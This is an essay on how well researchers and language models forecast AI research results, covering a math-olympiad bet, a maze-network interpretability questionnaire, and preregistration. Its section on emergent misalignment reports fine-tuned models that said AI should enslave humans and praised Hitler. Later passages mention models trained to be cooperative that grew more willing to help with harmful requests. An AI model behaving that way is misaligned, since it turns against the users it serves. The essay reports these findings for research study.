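In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AI had solved four of that year's six olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal, though it took longer than contestants are allowed. Yudkowsky earned nothing from this result under Christiano's rules.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on the Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would judge the outcome. He would accept proofs in ordinary or formal language, but give no partial credit. The AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. Developers could not run a hundred systems and report whichever did best, or adjust a system after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He said that AI progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.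 The market probability of gold was 45 percent on July 12.

A week later OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems within the time limits, scoring 35 of 42 points. Google DeepMind then announced the same score. The threshold for gold was exactly 35, which 67 of the 630 human contestants reached. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, but the olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's, so the bet did not depend on trusting a company's grading. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he had thought a gold in 2025 really unlikely.

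The market resolved to yes, and a reader of the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the outcome. Neither man posted an update about takeoff in the discussion under that post. One reader there admitted losing track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

Christiano correctly forecast, with 96 percent confidence, that AI would not solve the hardest problem. Neither system solved problem 6, which was the hardest by his rule. He got no credit because Yudkowsky had given no probability for it. In 2021 Christiano had also suggested a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put the chance at 20 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50 percent or more. If they had bet at 20 and 50 percent, Christiano would have won 0.68 bits in July 2025, canceling about two-thirds of his loss.

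### How much the gold medal taught

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold was poor evidence of new ability because the difficulty of the problems happened to be unevenly distributed. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems. He rated the five that the systems solved at 25 or below and the sixth at 50, a level he calls "brutal". Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below.

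Earlier systems had solved harder problems than these five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May 2025, and the system that won silver in 2024 had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the advance was in reliability, since each system produced five proofs without gaps and had only one submission per problem.

This is a good argument about the months before July 2025, but the bet covered nearly four years. In early 2022, a new theorem prover from OpenAI made news by solving two olympiad problems. If Deep Think and other models were close to gold by the spring of 2025, progress since 2022 had been faster than Christiano expected, whether or not the contest was easy. The easy problems do matter for the bet's exact result, because both systems might have missed gold if a second hard problem had replaced one of the five. Christiano would then have won 0.13 bits on almost the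 same evidence about AI.

The order of events also explains why nobody needed to change their mind much on the day itself. If Christiano had shared the market's 45 percent estimate in early July and had learned nothing else relevant since 2022, his credence in transformative AI by 2040 should already have risen from 25 to about 31 percent. The result would then have added only 9 of the 15 points he had said he would move. He had also said that a gold without the hardest problem would move him less. And he had surely learned much else by then, since ChatGPT had appeared and many forecasters had come to expect transformative AI well before 2040.

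### What the bet tested

The bet tested how soon AI would reach a certain level in competition mathematics. Either a rapid but gradual climb or a sudden leap would have won it for Yudkowsky. The actual progress had visible steps, from two problems in 2022 to four in 2024 and five in 2025. Someone who believes in gradual takeoff can accept all of this and conclude only that progress is faster than expected. Another reader of the original post made a similar point, that people had tended to confuse slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

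Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in 2021, when he asked whether a gold in 2024 would count against Christiano's view at all, since Christiano might reply that researchers had started using much larger models in a field where nobody had spent much money. He also said he would not be surprised if theorem provers produced shocking headlines in 2023 and won gold a year later. Roughly that happened, one year later than he described, but someone could have expected it without believing in sudden takeoff. One reader of the post had given gold a 30 percent chance on the intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. That reader scored 0.9 bits higher than Yudkowsky, but nobody has proposed this as a reason to adopt the reader's view of superintelligence.

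The best argument for treating the result as evidence about takeoff is that Christiano himself did so beforehand, with numbers, when he had no reason to favor Yudkowsky's side. But he did so because he thought a gold would point to engineering effort rather than smooth scaling, and the result only partly fits that reasoning. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get gold in a lucky year. Instead, general language models won gold working in ordinary language, and OpenAI credited new reinforcement learning methods and much more computing time per problem. The new methods support Christiano's reason for updating, but the extra computing time looks more like scaling. An update of less than 2.3 to 1 toward hard takeoff seems about right, which would leave someone who started at 30 percent below 50 percent.

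### Other bets between forecasters

Most bets involve money, which gives people a reason to be careful but reveals less about what they think. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet at 12 percent. Yudkowsky would have put in $12 and Christiano $88, with the winner taking the $100, and each would have expected to gain $4. An onlooker would have learned only that Yudkowsky's probability was above 12 percent and Christiano's below, so it helps to publish the probabilities as well.

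*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes such a bet on the same event, between a LessWrong writer and Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge it. The loser of a bet like this can decide after paying what the loss meant, whereas Christiano had written down beforehand what a gold medal would mean to him.

A bet offered in April 2022 to people who expected advanced AI soon covered several milestones, so its outcome depended less on a single lucky contest. Besides olympiad gold, the milestones included a robot that can wash dishes and put them away at nearly human speed, and a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. One reader, who worked with robots, predicted that no AI would win olympiad gold even by 2030.

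Long bets also tie up money. Traders on the Manifold market complained in 2022 that they could earn more on questions that resolved sooner, so even those who thought the price was badly wrong had little reason to correct it. The problem is worse for bets about catastrophe, because someone who correctly predicts the end of the world cannot collect. Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided both problems by betting credit rather than money on an early, harmless event, but the question they chose was only loosely connected to their disagreement.

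## Collecting predictions before publication: the maze-solving network

Forecasters can find out sooner whether they were right if the results already exist and only the researchers have seen them. Christiano and Yudkowsky, by contrast, waited more than three years to learn who had won their bet. In early 2023, Alex Turner's team had finished a first round of experiments on a small neural network that moves a mouse through mazes. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers to forecast what the team would report in a post titled *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, and the main results came out less than two weeks later. Other researchers have collected forecasts of language-model results in a similar way.

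### Shard theory and the mouse

Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had set out shard theory in 2022. According to the theory, training gives an agent many separate drives, called shards, instead of one goal. Each drive grows out of actions that were rewarded, and it is strongest in situations similar to those where the rewards came. In one of their examples, a baby tastes juice and develops a drive for it.

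The rival picture is an agent that pursues one fixed objective wherever it is. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan and Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless optimizer of this kind or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". This matters for alignment because a very capable system with one slightly wrong goal might leave nothing that people value, whereas a system with many drives might have some good ones.

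Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) introduced the mouse in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded agents for reaching cheese in randomly generated mazes. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner later ignored cheese elsewhere and competently went to the corner.

Turner's team chose a network from the same project, trained with the cheese placed at random within the top-right five-by-five squares. The network had 3.5 million parameters and took a small image of the whole maze as input. By the end of training it reached the cheese almost every time. The team then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The informative mazes have what Turner called a decision square, a fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the top-right corner. An agent that pursued only the cheese would always turn off there, while one that pursued only the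 corner never would. Under shard theory, an agent could have both drives, with strengths that depend on its surroundings.

### The questionnaire

Turner asked readers to copy his questions into a comment and answer them before reading anyone else's answers. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his hunches. Readers usually take publication as a sign that a method worked, and he wanted them to forecast from their own understanding of the network. The promise was weaker than preregistration because the team already knew its first results. He also added questions the team had not answered, so that the list would not give away the findings.

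Some questions were about the network's internal structure. Readers divided 100 percent probability among three possibilities: a single objective that the network plans toward, several goals that depend on context, or something weirder than either.

Other questions were about editing the network's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute as it turns an image into a move. Turner asked whether researchers could easily steer the mouse to a range of places in at least 75 percent of random mazes by changing at most 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of the activations by hand, or whether this was impossible.

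Another set of questions concerned the network's two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head estimates how much reward to expect from a position. Turner asked how often the most probable move would also lead to the position with the highest value estimate. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the network does not simply act on its estimate of reward.

Two respondents disagreed sharply about editing:

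| Claim | Respondent who doubted editing | Respondent who expected it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Changing 0.01% of activations is enough | 15% | 35% |
| Changing 0.1% is enough | 20% | 60% |
| Changing 1% is enough | 22% | 80% |
| Changing 10% is enough | 25% | 90% |
| Steering the mouse this way is impossible | 75% | 7% |
| The network has a single objective | 10% | 0.5% |
| It has several context-dependent goals | 40% | "depends on your definition" |
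| It has something weirder | 50% | 99% |

The doubter had talked to the team and warned that those discussions might have revealed some of the results. The doubter's starting assumption was always "against people finding the clean structure, even if it's there".

The gap between 75 and 7 percent arose partly because the two respondents saw different versions of the question. The doubter's version required success in 75 percent of mazes, which the doubter thought was far too much to expect. The other respondent's version, apparently from an earlier draft, did not include that condition and was only about whether researchers could steer the mouse to a range of places.

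They also seem to have read the value-head questions differently. Turner asked for the chance of *at least* 25, 50, 75, 95 and 99.5 percent agreement between the two heads. The doubter's five answers for decision squares were 30, 45, 20, 4 and 1 percent, which add up to 100, so they look like chances for separate ranges. On that reading, the doubter saw a 25 percent chance of at least 75 percent agreement, and the other respondent saw an 85 percent chance. The first results didn't show who was closer, because the team left this measurement for a later release.

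### What the team found

Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) published the first results on March 11 in a post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 69.1 percent of the time. A statistical model that used four distances in the maze predicted with 83.3 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach it.

These distances are strongly correlated, which can make a useless one look important. In April Peli Grietzer, who did the team's statistics, published a more careful analysis, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*. It covered 5,239 mazes, in which the mouse got the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. One of the four distances turned out to be a statistical artifact. The other three predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy:

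| Distance (shorter means the mouse is likelier to get the cheese) | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

Turner cared most about the last distance. An agent that simply prefers reward sooner should respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not to whether the cheese is close by on the other side of a wall. Based on shard theory, Turner expected this closeness to matter, and he had proposed testing it before the project began.

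The prediction was correct in the main sample, but it is the least secure of the three results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out this distance did not reduce accuracy. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, October 2023) also looked at 13 networks with different training regions for the cheese. The distance had no weight in three networks and the wrong sign in a fourth. Turner later wished he had not made this a headline result. Grietzer described a fairly simple agent that might produce the two stronger effects. It would value being near the corner, get a fixed bonus for the cheese and discount the future. He doubted this would fit the details, but he had not tested it.

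The steering results were more striking. About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids called channels. In eleven channels, the high values are where the cheese is. Turner guessed that moving the high value in one of them, channel 55, would move the mouse. The team set a single activation to a large positive number, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Turner had been too excited to record a prediction first, so he left no dated forecast of the project's best-known result.

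The steering worked well toward the top right and less well elsewhere. Mini and colleagues measured its success by the typical probability of each correct step on the direct path to the target. This probability averaged 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the eleven channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a detour only about 1.3 percent of the time, though it could still arrive by wandering. Moving the actual cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

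### Scoring the answers

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, grades a forecast by its squared distance from what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

One of Turner's claims was that the network stores at least some influences on its decisions in an obviously readable form, such as an activation that marks where the mouse is "trying" to go. The claim is true because of channel 55. The doubter had given it 65 percent, for a respectable score of (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. The other respondent gave two answers, 99 percent if early detection of the cheese counted and 15 percent if only the inputs to the last layer did, which score 0.0001 and 0.7225. Channel 55 is in the middle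 of the network but tracks the cheese, so the first reading seems closer.

Another respondent answered the detailed questions about distances, which asked for the effect of each one after controlling for the others. This person was 90 percent sure that a shorter straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square would make the network more likely to reach the cheese, and scored (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01. They were 92 percent sure that fewer steps between the two would also help. In Grietzer's analysis of six distances together, the network reached the cheese more often when there were more steps, so this answer scored (0.92 − 0)² = 0.8464. The average, 0.43, is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent both times. But without controlling for anything else, the network did reach the cheese more often when the path to the corner was short, and by that standard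 the second answer would have scored 0.0064.

Now take the claim on which the first two respondents were so far apart, that steering by small edits was impossible:

| | Doubter (75%) | Other respondent (7%) |
|---|---|---|
| If steering counts as possible | 0.75² = 0.5625 | 0.07² = 0.0049 |
| If it counts as impossible | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.93² = 0.8649 |

The winner depends entirely on the ruling, and the team did not publish one. In the discussion of the March post, Turner guessed that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left half of the time and to the bottom right 14 percent of the time. At those rates, the team probably could not have steered the mouse to a wide range of places in 75 percent of mazes. It could certainly have steered the mouse to some range of places, which is all that the other respondent's copy of the question required, so both respondents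 may have been right about the question they read.

### Questions that their own authors resolve

Two questions asked respondents to predict the researchers' conclusions rather than facts about the network. The first was whether "we will conclude" that the network combines a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part. The second was whether "we will conclude" that retraining is more promising than editing as a way to change how often the network goes to the cheese. The respondent who expected editing to work wrote "conclude what you want%" for both. The doubter asked what "we will conclude" and "more promising" meant, but still gave the first conclusion a 65 percent probability.

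The refusal was reasonable, because answering meant forecasting the opinion of a team whose leader helped invent the theory that the opinion would support. The team's opinion was also hard to determine. The March post called it a mistake to think the mouse's goals were just some combination of getting cheese and going to the top right, and described them as richer than that. By October, Mini and colleagues had concluded that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals".

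The choice of words changes the scores. With three options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors. If the answer is "several context-dependent goals", the doubter's forecast of 10, 40 and 50 percent scores 0.10² + 0.60² + 0.50² = 0.62, barely better than the 0.67 for dividing the probability equally. If the answer is "something weirder", the same forecast scores 0.42.

A numerical threshold would have helped only if someone had measured the result. One reader was 75 percent confident that the team would not find a way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time by editing less than 10 percent of activations. When this reader asked for the figures, Turner had only his guesses of 50 and 14 percent, one above the one-third threshold and one below it.

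Five people publicly gave a probability that the network had a single objective. Four said 10 percent or less, and one said 80 percent. The team's failure to find a single objective was therefore weak evidence for shard theory over what most respondents already believed. Turner wrote that the results falsified an extremely confident version of the view that training selects for goals that maximize reward. One reader asked whether anyone held that version.

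A commenter on the questionnaire suggested recording two forecasts for each result, one if a given auxiliary assumption holds and one if it does not, so that forecasters could not blame the assumption afterward.

### Offers to bet on a stronger agent

*Definitive confirmation of shard theory* (2023), an April Fools' post with a serious point, urged theorists to see how well they could predict current alignment results before forecasting superhuman AI. It argued that if a theory is correct, today's systems should show some evidence of it. A critic who commented on Grietzer's analysis thought the maze network was too weak to provide such evidence. The critic expected that by the time agents reached human-level ability, if not sooner, describing them as pursuing one goal would be simpler and more accurate.

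The critic proposed training DreamerV3, a more advanced learning algorithm, on the same mazes. The critic would bet at even odds that it would get the cheese more than 90 percent of the time when the cheese could be anywhere, and gave a 20 percent chance that it would do so more than 99 percent of the time. Turner said he would be "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second. He offered to study the algorithm and name odds if the critic thought they disagreed enough. The two do not seem to have agreed on terms, and nobody appears to have reported the experiment. The result might not have settled much, since Turner thought neither outcome would greatly strengthen or weaken the case for applying shard theory to language models.

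The critic also predicted that a slight change in training, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner too, would produce a mouse that almost always found the cheese. Turner expected that many slight changes would not have this effect. He pointed out that even a network trained with cheese across the top-right 15 by 15 squares sometimes went to that corner instead of the cheese.

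A later experiment provides inconclusive evidence on this. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a similar maze in which the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and varied how often it was somewhere else. With standard training, the mouse kept pursuing the corner until about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Moving the cheese in 1 percent of the mazes was not enough to change this behavior, which favors Turner if "slight" means a change that small, but the critic's example would have moved the cheese much more often.

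Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that concentrate training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods worked when only 1 percent of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The most powerful version, which used the exact best score for each maze, worked with only one such maze in 100,000. These results support the critic's broader suspicion that the mouse's mixed behavior depended a lot on how it was trained, though the mazes and networks were different from those Turner had studied.

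In the original network, how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse depends on context. When the maze has no walls, adding cheese mainly changes the mouse's moves nearby, and the effect on the network's later layers fades beyond about four squares along the diagonal. Yet simple classifiers can detect the cheese from activations throughout the network, wherever the mouse is, so the network represents distant cheese even though it hardly affects the mouse's moves.

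### The missing retrospective

Turner shared the results as promised. He had also promised to post the team's answers later in a retrospective, and the March post repeated that a review of the team's predictions would follow, but none seems to have appeared. The sentence promising the retrospective is missing from the copy of the questionnaire on Turner's website. Turner mentioned alongside the result that he had predicted the effect of straight-line distance, but readers can't see how many of the team's other predictions failed.

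The March post gives a few dated probability estimates. In January 2023, after seeing a simple edit make the mouse ignore cheese in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60 percent chance that similar edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35 percent on March 4, when some other edits failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65 percent on March 9, after getting further results and learning of related work. He later claimed credit for the forecast when Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot with altered activations that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing activations had by then become an active field of research, so he largely deserves the credit. However, the forecast was about whether a technique would work, and someone who rejected shard theory could have made the same one.

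## Surveys and preregistration before language-model experiments

Turner's maze questionnaire was an informal forecast survey. In such a survey, researchers describe an experiment to people who have not seen the result, collect their estimates, and compare these with what happened. The comparison shows whether informed outsiders would have expected the finding, which is hard to establish once everyone knows it.

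Preregistration keeps experimenters from reporting only the test that came out best. A survey does not, since a team could run a hundred experiments and ask outsiders to predict only the strangest result. But preregistration records only what one team expected, and the team's critics may have expected the same.

### The emergent-misalignment survey

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a finding they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) on examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a researcher asking one of them for three philosophical thoughts and reading in its reply that AI should enslave humans.

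The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the details in *On Emergent Misalignment* the week the paper came out. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though even those models often behaved well. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. But training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, caused some misalignment.

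Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the results to judge how surprising each item on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones, so respondents could not tell which had happened. The other items also provided a baseline, because high ratings for the real findings would mean little if people had rated everything as surprising. According to Evans, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

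When the paper came out, some readers said they would have expected the result. Evans answered one of them by pointing to the survey, and Mowshowitz wrote that it proved most such people were misremembering. That goes too far, because the survey shows only what its respondents expected, and the reader Evans answered replied that he disagreed with them. The survey does make such claims less believable, since the people making them had not published the prediction. One commentator said he had predicted the result, but he had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would unpredictably disturb others. Mowshowitz thought this prediction was correct but deserved little credit.

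Evans's better reply was that the paper contained many findings and a good theory should explain most of them. Someone who expects bad training data to make a model bad has to say why the computer security class makes such a difference.

The survey is limited as evidence about theories. Evans, who called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, reported its outcome only in words, and ratings of surprise can't be scored the way probabilities can. A result that surprises everyone equally also doesn't favor any of their theories over the others. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalization. The finding therefore counted against a picture that most researchers shared, and no school of alignment theory could cite it as a successful prediction.

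Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome" and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it to mean that a model's good qualities, including writing secure code, had become linked, so developers might get further with AI before it turned on them. He added that this did not change the eventual outcome he expected, and that a better explanation might prove his interpretation wrong within a week. He admitted his surprise, but he gave no probability beforehand, so nobody can calculate how much the result should have changed his views.

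Later papers have treated the episode as a sign that researchers predict generalization badly. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, list it among several results that "repeatedly" surprised the field, and conclude that predictions still depend on rules of thumb. Their mentor, Niels Warncke, also worked on the original paper. The conclusion is plausible, but a survey prompted by an odd result cannot show how often researchers are wrong. That would require surveying them about ordinary results too.

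Betley and colleagues also preregistered 48 test questions for the same project, according to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*. This guarded against reporting only the questions that drew the worst answers.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, did not wait for anyone to survey him. On May 5, 2024, he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, which came out later that month. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a language model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept people can recognize. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves the list:

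| What the paper would do | Casper's probability |
|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look meaningful | 99% |
| Change the model's behavior by adjusting hand-picked features | 95% |
| Show one hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% |
| Find and fix a harmful behavior that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% |
| Fine-tune through the features and beat standard methods | 20% |
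| Show that the autoencoder removes abilities it was not trained on | 20% |
| Use the autoencoder to detect anomalies | 15% |
| Do adversarial training on the features | 10% |
| Find and fix a new bug that was not in the training data | 5% |
| Make edits that nobody had chosen to suit the features | 5% |

Casper judged that the paper had achieved the first three things and none of the others. Those three were the only ones he had thought more likely than not. His forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.02, which is excellent, though he had pointed out beforehand that earlier papers had already done the first three.

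He also used the list to grade the paper. It earned 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it did not do, where p was his probability. This amounts to subtracting the number of achievements he expected from the number that occurred:

3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, but the score only weakly supports that. If the ten events were independent, the total would typically differ from his expected total by about one point, so −0.74 is unremarkable. His own probabilities implied a 33 percent chance that the paper would achieve none of the seven harder things, and the exact outcome that occurred was the most likely one.

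The score also depends heavily on one judgment. Casper did not count the paper's work on safety-relevant features as finding and fixing a harmful behavior, because Anthropic had not shown that its method could compete with others. His original entry said that the result would have to be competitive to be useful, but did not clearly make this a condition for the prediction to come true. If he had counted the work, the score would have been +0.26 and the paper would have exceeded his expectations.

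Readers of his review objected on other grounds. One asked whether steering the model through its features already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers should have picked the edits first and then compared the results with those of other editing methods. Another thought it was important to learn whether the technique worked on a large model at all, and noted that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but not that experiment. A third defended Casper by comparing the paper to a profitable company whose share price falls because investors had expected more.

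Casper's list served its main purpose by fixing his standard before he saw the paper, so he could not fairly be accused of inventing new demands afterward. He also suggested that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety research does, but no score on the list could show that. The list did give other people something to test. Traders on the Manifold market bet on whether at least eight of the ten things would happen within a year, on any model about as good as Anthropic's, and the market resolved to no.

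### Forecasts of METR's programming trial

METR asked forecasters for a number in its 2025 trial of AI coding tools, so the size of their error is clear. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. The experts who made forecasts got a detailed description of the study and up to $50 for accuracy.

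| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

All three groups were wrong about the direction of the effect. After doing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time.

The measured slowdown had a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, and it applied to the tools of early 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers now seemed to take 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took about 4 percent less. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent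 of those surveyed held back tasks for that reason. The experts were still wrong about the original trial, but within a year its result was no longer a reliable guide to how AI affects developers' speed.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistration is common in clinical trials and increasingly so in psychology. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI publication venues do not require it. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI papers use it, but in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (mid-2026), Vaccaro was still urging conferences, journals and funders to make it standard practice.

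Some teams have gone further than a typical psychology registration by using software to enforce the rules. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) tests neural networks that learn to represent fluids. Its code blocked access to two of the studies' sealed test sets unless the team had committed the registration and left it unmodified. The team disclosed that it had amended one of its three registrations seven minutes after committing it, before any evaluation. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) tested ways of shrinking language models against a threshold of three standard deviations, set in advance, and reported a negative result.

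*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, has the kind of public prediction ledger that alignment theory most lacks. The ledger marks every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and for most groups of predictions it lists a result that would falsify them. Of the seven such results that applied, two occurred.

These studies show that preregistration is practical for experiments on neural networks. None of them tests a dispute between alignment theorists, however, and a theorist would still have to say which results matter.

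### Objections to preregistration

The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes the problem worse, because a researcher can try many models, prompts and settings and report only the combination that worked. To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong shifts toward the number to strong shifts away from it.

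Publishing the code does not solve this, because it lets others repeat only the version the researcher chose to report. Preregistering a single version is also limited, since that version is one arbitrary choice among thousands. Vaccaro suggests preregistering a set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results.

A researcher could also experiment first and register afterward. Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompts and models they have already tried, which makes cheating riskier but depends on honesty. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) instead proposes registering the experiment for a model that nobody has released yet. No one outside the developer can have tested the prompts on it, and prompts tuned to get a result from one model often fail on another. The registration must state precisely which future models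 qualify. A drawback for alignment claims is that a theorist whose prediction fails on the new model can say that the new model is a different kind of system.

A more serious objection is that researchers cannot preregister discoveries they don't expect, such as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had trained their insecure models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. The models described themselves as poorly aligned, so the team checked whether they were. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore freely if they label the work as exploration, and should then confirm their findings in a separate registered study. This seems right, and the 48 registered questions show that one project can include both.

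Researchers may also worry that registering early reveals their plans to competitors. They can avoid this by first publishing only a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the text. This dates the plan, which they can release later. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the team froze a registration on October 26, 2026, and computed its hash, but the paper acknowledges that only the team's private repository records the time. Readers can check that the file has not changed since the hash was made, but not that the hash is older than the data. Even with public hashes, someone could post hashes of several contradictory plans and later reveal only the one that succeeded. A registry that shows how many plans each person has filed would prevent this.

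According to *Reproducibility*, researchers who have tried preregistration report more stress and longer projects, but on the whole still recommend it.

### Can language models predict research results?

Human experts are expensive to survey and soon hear about important results. A language model can make thousands of forecasts, and researchers can test it on any finding newer than its training data. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgment of AI systems and people, argues that such forecasts can save computing time, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome does not need to run it.

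In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters which of two research ideas had performed better. The leading models of the time did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained on 6,000 past comparisons and allowed to search older papers was right 77 percent of the time. On 45 comparisons in language processing, this system scored 64.4 percent, while the majority vote of five specialists scored 48.9. The gap is only suggestive, since it amounts to 29 correct answers against 22. But the specialists did no better than chance even though they were judging ideas in their own areas.

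Newer models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them how much a proposed change would help or harm a machine-learning program. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82 percent of the proposed changes, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the real outcomes. All five underestimated large effects. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found in tests on more than 2,600 experiments that records of earlier experiments also improve predictions.

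More information can also make forecasts worse. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models forecast the final loss, or error, of a training run from its early part. In one run the loss fell from 0.625 to 0.526. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 when it saw only the curve, but 0.210 when it also learned that the run would go through its data ten times. For runs of this kind, it usually explained that the model being trained would memorize the data. This was a reasonable idea, but Opus 5 gave it far too much weight.

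Predicting misalignment has proved harder. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data would significantly increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. They measured the faults with multiple-choice tests, whose results may not match behavior in open conversation. They scored each forecaster by the chance that it would rank a random case where the fault appeared above a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

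Chen and colleagues then built a system that scored 0.80. One model reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly they encourage misbehavior, and a simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often each fault usually appears. The system's Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for a forecaster who always answered 22 percent, the approximate share of cases in which the faults appeared. The formula relies mostly on the rating for breadth, which Chen and colleagues included because of the research on emergent misalignment. Because they designed the system after the surprise of 2025 and drew on it, the system's success does not mean that it would have predicted that surprise.

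In a similar study, Hunter and colleagues measured how training a model to show one trait changes its other traits. Some of their results were as odd as the original finding. For example, training models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes. Results from the same experiment on other models predicted the changes much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

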